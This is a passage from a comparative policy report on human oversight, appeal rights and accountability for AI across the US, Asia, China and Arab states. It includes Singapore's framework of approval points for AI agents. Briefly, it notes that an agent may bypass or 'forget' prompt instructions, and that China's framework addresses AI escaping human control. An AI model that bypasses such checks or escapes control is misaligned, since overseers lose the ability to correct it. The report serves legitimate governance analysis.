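The fullest American statement of the idea was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had no legal force. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, published it in October 2022. Under its fifth principle, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human where appropriate, and reach a person who can quickly consider and remedy a problem. The fallback also applies when a system fails outright, such as when an identity check cannot recognise somebody's face.

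The right to opt out is stronger than the right to appeal because people can use it before a decision is made. Someone who expects the software to misread an unusual employment history can ask for a human before being refused. Opting out also costs the organisation more, since it has to keep enough trained staff to do the work by hand.

The White House removed the Blueprint from its website when President Trump took office in January 2025. As a white paper, it needed no formal repeal. Much of its content had already passed into a memorandum with more force, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued on 28 March 2024. The memorandum set minimum practices for federal agencies whose AI affects people's rights or safety. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces this history in detail, though Friedler helped to write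 the Blueprint and so has some stake in its legacy. President Trump's OMB replaced the memorandum on 3 April 2025 but, to the surprise of many, kept much of its structure.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* contains the current rules, which bind agencies when AI is "high-impact". AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This can be true even if a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer. It can still argue that the AI output was only one input among several, and so not a principal basis. The EU's Court of Justice left room for a similar argument when it asked whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score.

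*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists seven minimum practices for high-impact AI: testing; impact assessment; monitoring; staff training; feedback from users and the public; human oversight, intervention and accountability; and "consistent remedies or appeals". Affected people should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. The list leaves out the right to opt out and notice to people whom the AI has disadvantaged, both of which the 2024 memorandum required, with some exceptions, for systems that affected rights. Dropping notice weakens the appeal, because a veteran who doesn't know that software ranked her case is unlikely to contest the ranking.

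Agencies had 365 days to document that they followed the practices, until 3 April 2026, and must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. Few of the texts compared so far contain so direct a sanction. But OMB also left several exits:

- An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".
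- Limited pilot programmes are exempt, though agencies should apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in and out when possible.
- Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the practices at all.

Saudi Arabia dropped a comparable waiver from its draft principles. The American waiver has tighter procedural limits. The officer must justify each waiver in writing, certify it again every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as the law permits, so outsiders can count the waivers and criticise the reasons.

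OMB's memorandum does not apply to private firms' own use of AI. The best-known federal text for them is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage, and recourse has a modest place in the last two. Under these, organisations should set up ways for affected communities to report problems and "appeal system outcomes", use what they learn to evaluate the system, and plan for appeal and override after launch. Appeals therefore provide evidence about the model as well as remedies for individuals. If thirty customers with short credit histories win their appeals, for example, the developer has found a fault that a supervisor reading one file at a time might miss.

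An American who is refused a phone contract would get more help from the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which doesn't mention AI. A company that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them so and name the agency that supplied it. The person can dispute inaccurate data, and the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. Like the Saudi right to correction, this doesn't help if the scoring method is poor. Several states also regulate automated decisions by companies, but there is no general federal right to have a human reconsider one.

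### What audits have found about public bodies

There is little evidence on compliance, and most of it concerns paperwork. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed Canada's first federal AI register, which the government released in November 2025. The register lists 409 systems from 42 institutions, although the government has over 200 departments and agencies. About 86% of the systems are for internal use, and 44% were still in development.

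The researchers coded each entry for how it presented data, uncertainty, training and staff discretion. Entries rarely explained how workers learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures, and many didn't mention uncertainty. The researchers concluded that the register offers "visibility without contestability". They studied the entries and didn't observe offices at work, so a department whose entry has little detail may still train its staff well. The Directive's assessments, which departments publish separately, contain information that the register lacks.

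Two cited entries show why a human final decision and recourse may not be enough. One tool highlights "essential details" for officers who assess whether an employer needs a foreign worker. The officer decides, but the software has already influenced what the officer reads. The other tool identifies employment insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. If it wrongly set a case aside, the claimant might never receive a new decision to appeal.

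The federal Directive doesn't cover Ontario, which has its own AI directive. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), by the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, examined the province's compliance with that directive. It found that the responsible ministry didn't address gaps in the vendor's test reports for a facial recognition service, which people will have to use to prove their identity for online government services. The auditors called for more testing for bias.

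Auditors elsewhere have found similar omissions. The Australian National Audit Office reported in February 2025 that 74% of the tax office's AI models in production had no completed data ethics assessment. The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the government's register of algorithmic tools contained only 33 records, although central departments were supposed to publish there. In 2023, under earlier rules, the US Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate data in the AI inventories of 15 of 20 agencies.

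The ICO drew on voluntary discussions with more than 30 British employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026). Employers that volunteer to talk to their regulator are probably more careful than the rest.

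## Asia: oversight scaled to harm in Singapore and its neighbours, controllability in China

Since 2019 the government of Singapore has offered companies a method for deciding whether to automate a decision and how much to involve people in it, based on how much harm a wrong decision could do. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted the method for its region, and Japan, South Korea and India also expect more care where the risk is greater. China's official texts instead start from the requirement that AI must stay controllable, and they are less clear about who should control it.

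### Singapore's matrix of probability and severity

The method comes from the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's data protection regulator, which first tested its ideas in a discussion paper in June 2018. It then released PDPC's *Model AI Governance Framework* (2019) at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes the second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), as voluntary and still Singapore's main guidance for AI that predicts or classifies. The PDPC tried to turn existing ethical principles into business practices, and chose not to write new ones or deal with legal liability.

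The PDPC distinguishes three levels of human involvement: in, over and out of the loop. It treats "over the loop" as the same as "on the loop". A doctor who uses software to suggest diagnoses but makes the final diagnosis is in the loop. A driver who changes a route planned by a GPS system is over the loop, though this is a loose example, since the driver originally picked the route. With the human out of the loop, the AI has full control "without the option of human override", as when a shop's website recommends products.

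To choose between them, a company goes through roughly these steps:

1. It sets out its commercial objective, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions.
2. It weighs that objective against the risks, guided by its corporate values.
3. It places the decision on a matrix with two axes, the probability of harm to the person concerned and the severity of that harm. Each is either high or low.
4. It picks a level of human involvement, records its reasoning and reviews the choice regularly.

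The PDPC works through one example, an online shop that wants to automate its food recommendations. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides whether to buy, so the PDPC chooses a human-out-of-the-loop approach, however common bad recommendations are. It doesn't work through a severe case or assign a level of human involvement to the two high-severity squares of the matrix.

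In the second edition, the PDPC made clear that besides probability and severity, a company may consider whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible, and whether involving a human is feasible or meaningful. Feasibility was decisive for Grab, a ride-hailing company that allocates more than 5,000 trips a minute. If a reviewer needed six seconds for each trip, Grab would need 500 people checking trips at all times. Grab also judged that a poor allocation rarely endangers anyone, and it left the human out of the loop.

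Feasibility is a good reason for less oversight in Grab's case because the harm is also small, but it is a weak reason on its own. The PDPC's other examples are high-speed financial trading and driverless vehicles, where approving each decision is impractical but the harm can be severe. A company could therefore cite the speed of its own system as grounds for less oversight. The PDPC partly addresses this by advising companies to let a person take control of safety-critical systems, or to ensure the system can shut down safely where human control isn't possible. It also advises companies to consider doing without AI when using it ethically would cost more than it brings in.

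Two financial examples involve closer oversight. Suade Labs, which sells software for regulatory reporting, keeps a human in the loop because a wrong result is expensive and takes legal knowledge to spot. When its staff tune the model, however, they are only over the loop. DBS Bank used the matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and chose a human over the loop, Computer Weekly reported. The authorities publicised all three companies as models to follow, so their choices don't show how a firm under pressure to cut staff would fill in the matrix. Each company estimates the harm itself, starting from its commercial objective.

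The matrix distinguishes rare catastrophes from frequent nuisances better than the Saudi risk score because it shows severity separately. The Saudi score multiplies likelihood by impact, so it can give both the same number.

The PDPC also thinks it "reasonable" to offer consumers a human review of fully automated decisions that may materially affect them. Companies can let customers opt out of AI altogether, but the PDPC lets them weigh the cost and complexity of running a second system. Where they offer no opt-out, it suggests a channel for reviewing decisions. Under its advice on explanations, a lender could tell a refused applicant, "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower", which gives the applicant something to check and dispute.

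### Approval points for AI agents

The 2020 method works best when a company can say in advance what a system decides. This is harder with AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps, such as updating a customer database or making a payment. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced a separate framework for agents in January 2026 and stressed that humans are "ultimately accountable" (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which also acts as the PDPC, published the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May. It incorporates comments from more than 60 companies and is also voluntary.

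The IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". It advises companies to define points at which an agent has to stop and get approval:

- before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in health care
- before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or paying someone
- when the agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
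- wherever the user has asked for it, such as for purchases above a certain amount

Singapore mentioned reversibility in a footnote in 2020 and now treats it as one of the main tests for human oversight. Under this approach, an agent should ask for approval before making an irreversible payment, even if it rarely makes payment errors. This brings Singapore closer to UNESCO's principle of final human determination, which also depends on whether a decision can be undone.

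Much of the IMDA's advice is about keeping approvals from becoming automatic. Requests should be short and make the risk clear, without pages of raw logs. For a complicated task, the person might edit the agent's plan before it starts, and for a risky one, the company can require a written reason for approving or rejecting it. The IMDA prefers approval rules that the software enforces over instructions in the agent's prompt, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction. If the approver is unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

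The IMDA also suggests that companies audit the approvers by measuring how often they reject or change what an agent proposes and how long they take, since a low rejection rate or very quick answers may mean that they are approving proposals without checking them. The rejection rate is hard to interpret alone, because an attentive reviewer of a very reliable agent would also reject almost nothing. A company could plant some errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

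The framework's most detailed company example is from Dayos, a Singapore software firm that handed its internal IT requests to an AI agent. Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether human review was realistic, but not on probability.

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Password resets | Act once the employee who asked confirms, with biweekly audits of a sample |
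| 30% | Diagnosing a failed connection between systems | Propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

The bottom row has no equivalent among the three levels of 2020, which all assume that AI is involved. In the top row, the employee who confirms is also the person affected, and so has more reason to notice a mistake than a clerk approving decisions about strangers would.

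The IMDA says organisations remain answerable for what their agents do. It proposes dividing responsibilities among leaders who set the permitted uses, product teams who build and monitor the agents, security staff, and users. PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. Specialists check each draft, but a "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for arranging oversight. This lets an outsider trace accountability beyond the person who gave final approval.

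When a supplier provides the agent, the IMDA advises companies to settle obligations by contract, ask for logs of the agent's actions, and reconsider the project if gaps remain. This should help companies sort out responsibility among themselves, but a customer harmed by the agent isn't a party to those contracts.

### How ASEAN took up the matrix

Singapore leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance and clearly influenced the regional text. ASEAN (2024) published its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024, on behalf of its then ten member states. The Guide has the same two axes and three levels of involvement as Singapore's framework, and nearly the same wording on reversibility and feasibility, including the examples of trading and driverless cars. One Asia Lawyers (2026) note that the Guide is not legally binding and suspect some European influence on its risk-based approach.

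The ASEAN Guide adds three risk levels to Singapore's matrix, which makes it less tidy than the original. Minimal-risk systems, where both the severity and probability of harm are low, may run with minimal human intervention. Medium-risk systems need either full or supervisory control. People should closely control high-risk systems, which have high severity "and/or" high probability of harm.

| Severity | Probability | Singapore, 2020 | ASEAN, 2024 |
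| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Human out of the loop, in the shop example | Minimal risk |
| Low | High | Human out of the loop, in the same example | High risk, if "and/or" is literal |
| High | Low | No level assigned | High risk, if "and/or" is literal |
| High | High | No level assigned | High risk, human in the loop |

A literal reading puts three of the four squares at high risk and leaves none for medium risk. It would also class a shop's recommendation system as high-risk if it often suggested the wrong snack, although ASEAN gives product recommendations as an example of the human being out of the loop. ASEAN probably meant medium risk to cover the mixed cases, such as severe but unlikely harm. A company facing such a harm can still find support in the text for either reading, and its choice determines whether a supervisor is enough.

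ASEAN's Guide explains better than Singapore's 2020 text what a human in the loop has to do. The person must understand what influenced the AI's recommendation and take the time to assess it. The Guide warns of automation bias, or "rubber stamping risk". It also makes deployers accountable for the decisions AI systems make, which is clearer than the Saudi list of four groups with moral responsibility.

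ISEAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, credits the Guide with promoting human involvement but doubts that smaller firms can afford its checks and warns of shortages of skilled staff. ASEAN partly agrees, saying that an ethics board may be too onerous for a small company. The problem is worse for oversight itself, because a small lender that can't hire anyone able to question a credit model can't put a human in the loop in any meaningful way, whatever level of human involvement the matrix assigns.

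The Guide covers only "traditional" AI. ASEAN later added a supplement on generative AI (ASEAN, 2025) and set out a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030 (ASEAN, 2025), which draws on the Guide's recommendations to governments.

### Japan, South Korea and India

Under Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries issued in April 2024, businesses should fit their precautions to the size and likelihood of a possible harm, the same two factors that Singapore uses. The guidelines address developers, providers and business users of AI separately, and their ten common principles include human-centricity and accountability. Under the accountability principle, businesses should name a responsible person and use contracts or voluntary commitments to settle how responsibilities are divided. The guidelines are soft law, and the AI Promotion Act that Japan passed in 2025 has no penalties for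 companies.

South Korea began with soft law as well. Its ethics standards of December 2020 contain three principles (human dignity, the common good of society, and using technology for its proper purpose) and ten requirements. The requirements include accountability but not human oversight, although developers should try to let users control a system when it makes an obvious error.

The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, goes much further. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in areas such as health care, hiring and loan screening, must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. They also need plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users. South Korea's oversight duty is in force nearly two years before the EU's. Unlike the EU's law, the Act does not list what overseers must be able to do, and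 its highest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), compared with €15 million or more in the EU. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

India's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, are voluntary. Human oversight comes under "People First", one of seven principles, and accountability is another. The guidelines advise against a separate AI law for now. They propose "graded" liability instead, which would depend on a party's role in making or running the system, how risky the system was, and whether the party took proper care.

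### China's 2021 Ethical Norms

None of these governments expects a person to control every system. In China's Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, which a state committee of specialists published on 25 September 2021, AI is to be "always under human control". The Norms apply to anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. According to the translation in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), by a research centre at Georgetown University, people should have full power to make their own decisions, and three more specific rights:

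- to accept or reject a service that AI provides
- to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time
- to stop an AI system's operation at any time

CSET translates the verb in the last of these as "terminate", while the Montreal AI Ethics Institute uses "suspend". The Chinese verb, *zhōngzhǐ* (中止), normally means a halt that may be temporary, so "suspend" is closer.

The Norms give these rights to *rénlèi*, "humans" or "humankind". The first two rights make sense for an individual user, who can decline a chatbot or leave the conversation. But if any user could suspend a system, one borrower who was refused a loan could switch off a bank's credit scoring for everyone. The Montreal institute expects the requirements to be "extremely burdensome" for companies, which would certainly be true on that reading. More plausibly, users may end their own sessions, and somebody in charge must always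 be able to stop the whole system, though the Norms do not identify that person.

The Norms also do not vary the oversight they require with the potential harm. A human-out-of-the-loop system, as the PDPC defines it, has no human override, so it would fall short of the Norms even if its task were low-risk, such as recommending snacks.

On accountability, the document makes humans "the ultimately responsible entities" and calls on everyone involved to accept investigation and not evade responsibility. CSET notes that it has no enforcement method or punishments. It still went further than earlier Chinese texts, which Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS described to the South China Morning Post as only "high-level principles".

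### Article 24: a right to refuse in law

Part of the right to refuse became enforceable on 1 November 2021, when the Personal Information Protection Law took effect. Article 24 requires organisations that use automated decisions to make the process transparent and the results fair, which includes not setting unreasonably different prices for different customers. When they use automated decisions to send people information or marketing, they must offer an option that doesn't target personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse, as the state news agency Xinhua (2021) reported. When an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means.

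Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025) describes the third rule in almost the same words as Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody objects, whereas in China the person has to invoke the right. But China's Article 24 has no exceptions for contracts or consent, so a company can't remove the right through a consent box on an application form. Like the Saudi rule, Article 24 covers only decisions made solely by automation. Baker McKenzie adds that organisations must assess the impact on personal information before they start automated decision-making, and keep the records for at least three years.

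The law also applies to state bodies, but the rules for them are less settled. The Chinese legal scholar Wang reports in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* that no national statute defines automated decisions by government. Wang also says the law does not define "automated decision-making", but this seems to be a mistake, since *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (Creemers and Webster, 2021) mentions a definition in Article 73.

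Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, give users another control. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, providers must let users turn off personalised recommendations and must explain the basic logic to them. Providers whose algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also file those algorithms with the authorities and carry out a security assessment. These requirements give the state information about the algorithms that users never see.

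### Keeping AI from escaping control

Chinese authorities have since extended "control" to cover the danger that AI might act against human intentions. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, comes from a standards body that *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes as China's most influential on AI. Version 1.0, released a year earlier, was more of a "declaration" of goals, according to *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025), from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs. It already mentioned an extreme scenario in which AI develops self-awareness beyond human control. The newsletter attributes the quick revision to AI progressing faster than expected, including the arrival of AI agents and cheap open models.

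Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework has technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by a European standards expert in China. It also has a new principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap" because the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control, China Daily reported. In his commentary on the website of China's internet regulator, he wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

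That list mixes different kinds of control. Preventing loss of control over a powerful system is in everyone's interest, whoever governs, but the government decides what counts as "social stability". Sheehan and Singer, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, likewise find growing concern over loss of control alongside the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content.

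### Ethics review since April 2026

The framework is guidance, but the rules on ethics review are binding. The industry ministry and nine other government bodies issued them as trial measures on 3 April 2026, and they took effect immediately. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) describes them as China's first dedicated regulations of this kind. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) contains a full unofficial translation.

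The measures cover AI research, development and other activities that may raise ethical risks, such as risks to human dignity, health or public order. Universities, companies and other organisations doing this work must set up an ethics committee. The head of a project applies to the committee, or to an outside service centre if there is no suitable committee, with a technical plan and a risk assessment. At least five members must attend the review meeting, and the committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It follows up on approved projects, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end them.

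Controllability is one of the six review criteria. The committee considers whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in the basic operation" of the system, and whether the developers have plans for monitoring and emergencies. This is the part of the measures closest to the 2021 rights, but it is a criterion for the committee to weigh and gives users no claim against the company.

Three kinds of project also need a second review by experts whom local or central authorities convene:

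- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion, social mobilisation or "social consciousness"
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations with risks to safety or health

The ethics committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion and follows up at least every six months, according to the trade newspaper China Electronics News. Developers can skip the second review if they already need a registration or permit under other AI rules that include ethical requirements. If a project's risks are no greater than those of daily life, two committee members can review it.

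China's measures also scale oversight to risk, and in this respect they resemble Singapore's matrix more than the wording of the 2021 Norms. In Singapore the company alone judges the risk, while in China the state lists the riskiest types of project and takes part in reviewing them. Organisations that break the Chinese rules face penalties under existing laws on data, cybersecurity and science. Neither approach requires a person to approve individual decisions. The Chinese committee approves projects, which puts its members in command.

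Geopolitechs reports that, separately from the measures, Chinese audits of ride-hailing and food-delivery algorithms now require human override functions to protect workers from exploitation. Grab's trip allocation has no human override by the PDPC's definition, so it might fail such an audit.

It is too early to know how strict the committees will be. In May 2026 the industry ministry launched a pilot programme in regions that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

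### Whose control

The Chinese authorities present controllability as protection for people. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) lists human well-being, fairness, and controllability and trustworthiness among the focuses of ethics review, and the 2021 Norms call for "people-centered" AI. Binding rules support this account by giving Chinese users the right to refuse certain automated decisions and to switch off personalised feeds.

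Outside analysts put more weight on the state's interests. A model that can influence public opinion normally needs the second expert review even if it endangers nobody's health or safety. This fits the concern with information content that Sheehan and Singer attribute to the Communist Party. Geopolitechs finds the criteria broadly in line with the OECD's principles and the EU's AI Act, but concludes that the design preserves "the state's ultimate supervisory authority".

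Much of the disagreement goes away if the question is who can do what under each text.

| Text | The user can | The company must | The state can |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical Norms, 2021 | Refuse, withdraw, suspend, with no means of enforcement | Accept responsibility | Not penalise a breach under the Norms themselves |
| Article 24, in force 2021 | Demand an explanation and refuse a fully automated major decision | Be transparent and fair | Enforce the law, including by fines |
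| Recommendation rules, 2022 | Turn off personalisation | Explain the basic logic | Require filing and a security assessment |
| Ethics review measures, 2026 | Report violations | Have a committee approve and monitor projects | Convene experts for listed projects and penalise breaches |

In China, users mostly control their own dealings with a service. The company controls the system, and the state has its strongest powers over systems that can influence opinion. European authorities can also order companies to withdraw dangerous systems, so state power over AI is not unique to China. China is unusual in putting influence on "social consciousness" in the same class as risks to life and health.

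A defender could reply that mass manipulation is a harm and that the EU also bans some manipulative AI. The strength of that reply depends on who decides that an influence is harmful. In the Chinese review, the developer's own committee decides, along with experts convened by the authorities. A developer who disagrees with the committee has three working days to appeal, but the measures provide no appeal for users who would have preferred the system unchanged.

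## Other Arab states, Africa and Latin America: international principles joined to regional values

China's reviewers consider how AI affects "social consciousness" as well as individual users. Several Arab and African governments also want oversight to protect a community, usually its religion, culture or customs. They combine this aim with principles borrowed from UNESCO, the OECD and the EU.

The United Arab Emirates government's *AI Ethics* guidelines (2022) address AI decisions that can cause harm without affecting any one person enough to make them complain. They give the example of a website that uses AI to choose what people see. No single choice affects a user much, but on a popular site any bias reaches many people. The guidelines call these "significant-at-scale" decisions and cover them alongside decisions that matter to one person, such as a redundancy. A right of appeal is little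 use for decisions that matter only at scale, because hardly anyone would appeal against a recommended video. The government instead suggests a "crowd challenge", in which enough complaints trigger an investigation of the whole process, though operators only "could consider" setting one up.

Applying community values is difficult because someone has to decide what they are. For example, a teacher who overrides an AI tutor's accurate answer because it offends local custom protects the parents who hold to that custom, but leaves the pupil who asked without the accurate answer. An overseer who answers to a community may therefore have to decide against the individual whom oversight normally protects.

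### The United Arab Emirates: from guidelines to a charter

The UAE's 2022 guidelines have eight principles, none of which is human oversight. Provisions on oversight come mainly under accountability, robustness and human-centred AI. The guidelines apply only to systems that make or inform "significant decisions".

Under the accountability principle in the UAE guidelines, responsibility lies with those who design, develop and deploy a system, not with the system itself. Operators, the guidelines' term for deployers, should give people a way to challenge significant decisions. They should also "consider" letting people opt out and using human reviewers who can overturn decisions. Because operators need only consider human review, they could have software handle the appeals and still follow the guidelines. For "critical" decisions, such as a guilty verdict that carries a life sentence, the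 guidelines call for an external audit.

In one of the government's examples, a bank lets customers contest an automated loan decision and have a human review it. Customers must justify their challenge on a form, partly to deter those without good reason. In another example, someone refused a credit card learns that the algorithm considered credit history, age and postcode, but not why it rejected the application. A customer told only this would have little basis for a challenge. The guidelines advise operators to consider giving reasons for specific decisions on request, and the usefulness of the appeal procedure depends heavily on whether operators do so.

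Under the robustness principle, designated individuals should be able to override or reverse the decisions of systems that significantly affect people's lives. This resembles the Saudi requirement that authorised users be able to intervene. The human-centred principle goes further on decisions about lethal force, life or death, which should not be given to AI systems at all. The accountability principle is looser, calling only for a human operator to validate and verify life-and-death decisions. A doctor who confirms a machine's choice of which patient gets the last ventilator would satisfy the accountability principle but perhaps not the human-centred one.

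The human-centred principle also includes a broad statement that humanity should "make the final decision, with AI in an assisting role". This statement concerns humanity's power to govern itself, so it is hard to apply to an individual decision such as a loan refusal.

*The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes human oversight the sixth of its twelve principles and governance and accountability the seventh, with one sentence on each. The sixth stresses the "irreplaceable value of human judgment and human oversight" in correcting errors and biases, in line with ethical values and social standards. The seventh stresses the importance of governance and accountability for the ethical and transparent use of AI.

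So human oversight became more prominent but less specific. The Charter has no override, audit or appeal procedure, and doesn't identify who should oversee what. It made the community's role clearer, though. In 2022 the system was supposed to follow the community's norms, whereas in 2024 human overseers apply social standards, among other criteria, when they correct the system.

The Charter doesn't seem to have replaced the guidelines. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas*, which describes the law as of September 2025, quotes both as general, non-binding guidance. The Charter makes a general commitment and the older guidelines add practical advice, but organisations can ignore either without penalty.

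### The Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World

The Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO), a body similar to UNESCO whose members are mostly Muslim-majority countries, launched the Riyadh Charter with SDAIA in September 2024. All 53 member states had approved it by March 2025, according to Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Supports Saudi Arabia's Leadership in Shaping Global AI Ethics*.

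ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a paper for a meeting of education ministers, sets out why another charter was necessary. ICESCO found three weaknesses in existing ones:

- They present their principles as universal but don't account for differences between societies.
- They try to cover every sector, so they stay general and abstract.
- They don't distinguish public institutions' AI from commercial AI.

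It answered with a "local universal", meaning principles that come from the culture and morality of the Islamic world but make sense to everyone. It also limited the charter to its own fields of education, science and culture, and promised separate guidance for public and private uses. Only the first of the three weaknesses has to do with Islam, and a secular organisation could have fixed the other two.

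In the Riyadh Charter, ICESCO separates principles for AI systems, for people and for institutions. The principles for people are virtues that developers and users should have, such as wisdom, competence and responsibility. The principles for governance are human control over AI systems, accountability for their effects, and mechanisms for "redress and compensation" where AI causes harm. The charter gives compensation more weight, at least on paper, than the Saudi text of 2023, where it appears only as two items on a checklist.

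ICESCO presents "truth and authenticity" as a new principle that demands more than transparency, because AI should also contribute to knowledge and protect the integrity of intellectual work. This could give human overseers more to check. For example, a lecturer reviewing AI-written course material would have to ask whether it is true and worth teaching, as well as whether students know that a machine wrote it.

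ICESCO describes no enforcement mechanism for the charter. Its recommendations include training, research networks and an annual ministerial conference. In December 2025, ICESCO and SDAIA signed an agreement to put the charter into practice (ICESCO, 2025). The principles in ICESCO's announcement match SDAIA's own seven, so a Saudi organisation that already follows those probably has little to change.

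In May 2025 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists attached to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, separately ruled in its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI is permissible by default on six conditions. The purpose and results of AI must be lawful, it must bring benefit and prevent harm, and it must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols. The other three conditions concern information and rights, security, and honesty and transparency.

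None of the jurists' six conditions requires human oversight. They are mostly about what AI does, and a fully automatic system could meet all of them. The academy also recommended a study of whether to grant AI legal personality. That recommendation doesn't endorse the idea, which UNESCO's Recommendation rejects.

### Egypt, the Gulf Cooperation Council and Qatar

Egypt's Charter for Responsible AI, which its National Council for AI issued in April 2023, includes the phrase "final human determination", which SDAIA left out. The charter states that this determination is always in place, so people are in charge of decisions and can modify, stop or retire a system. Unlike UNESCO, Egypt doesn't reserve the phrase for grave decisions. However, the charter seems to treat the power to stop a system as sufficient, and someone on the loop could have that power.

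The charter is soft law. In March 2026 the council added National Guidelines for Trustworthy and Responsible AI, which apply to the public and private sectors, according to Digital Policy Alert's entry on the release (2026). iAfrica's *Egypt Publishes National Guidelines for Responsible AI Development and Deployment* reports that the guidelines contain methods, metrics and compliance checklists for developers, data scientists and compliance officers. Like Saudi Arabia, Egypt issued principles first and then procedures for applying them.

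The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a bloc of Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman, has a joint Guiding Manual on the Ethics of AI Use, issued by its committee of ministers for digital government. Bahrain adopted the manual in July 2025 alongside a national policy for government bodies. Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority (2025) says the manual reflects human dignity, Islamic principles and "GCC national identity". The core principles it lists are human autonomy, safety and reliability, justice and non-discrimination, and privacy and data security, but accountability is not among them. The Gulf's prosecutors have a separate document with ten principles, including oversight, according to Qatar News Agency's *GCC Attorneys General, Public Prosecutors Approve Ethics Document for AI* (2023).

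The news site AI in Arabia (2026) reported that Qatar had published a binding 68-page AI ethics code in April 2026, with full enforcement from April 2027. No official text confirms the report, so the code shouldn't be counted as law. If the report were right, Qatar would be the first Gulf state with enforceable rules of this kind, including a route to redress for people affected by automated decisions.

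Qatar's communications ministry has published two sets of ethical guidelines on its *Guidelines* page, one on using AI and one on developing and deploying it. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Qatar*, the law firm Al Ansari describes the second set as non-binding and lists human oversight and accountability among its principles. Qatar also has a binding text with a very small scope. Since January 2026, parties to cases before the Qatar International Court must follow the court's directive on using AI, according to Qatar News Agency.

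On 5 December 2026 Qatar launched an ethical charter for AI in humanitarian work with the United Kingdom, Qatar University and United Nations bodies. It is one of the region's most specific texts on human oversight. According to Qatar Day's *Qatar Launches Ethical Charter for AI Use in Humanitarian Work* (2026), the charter requires human review of high-risk decisions, lets affected people understand and challenge outcomes, and provides for suspending or withdrawing unsafe systems.

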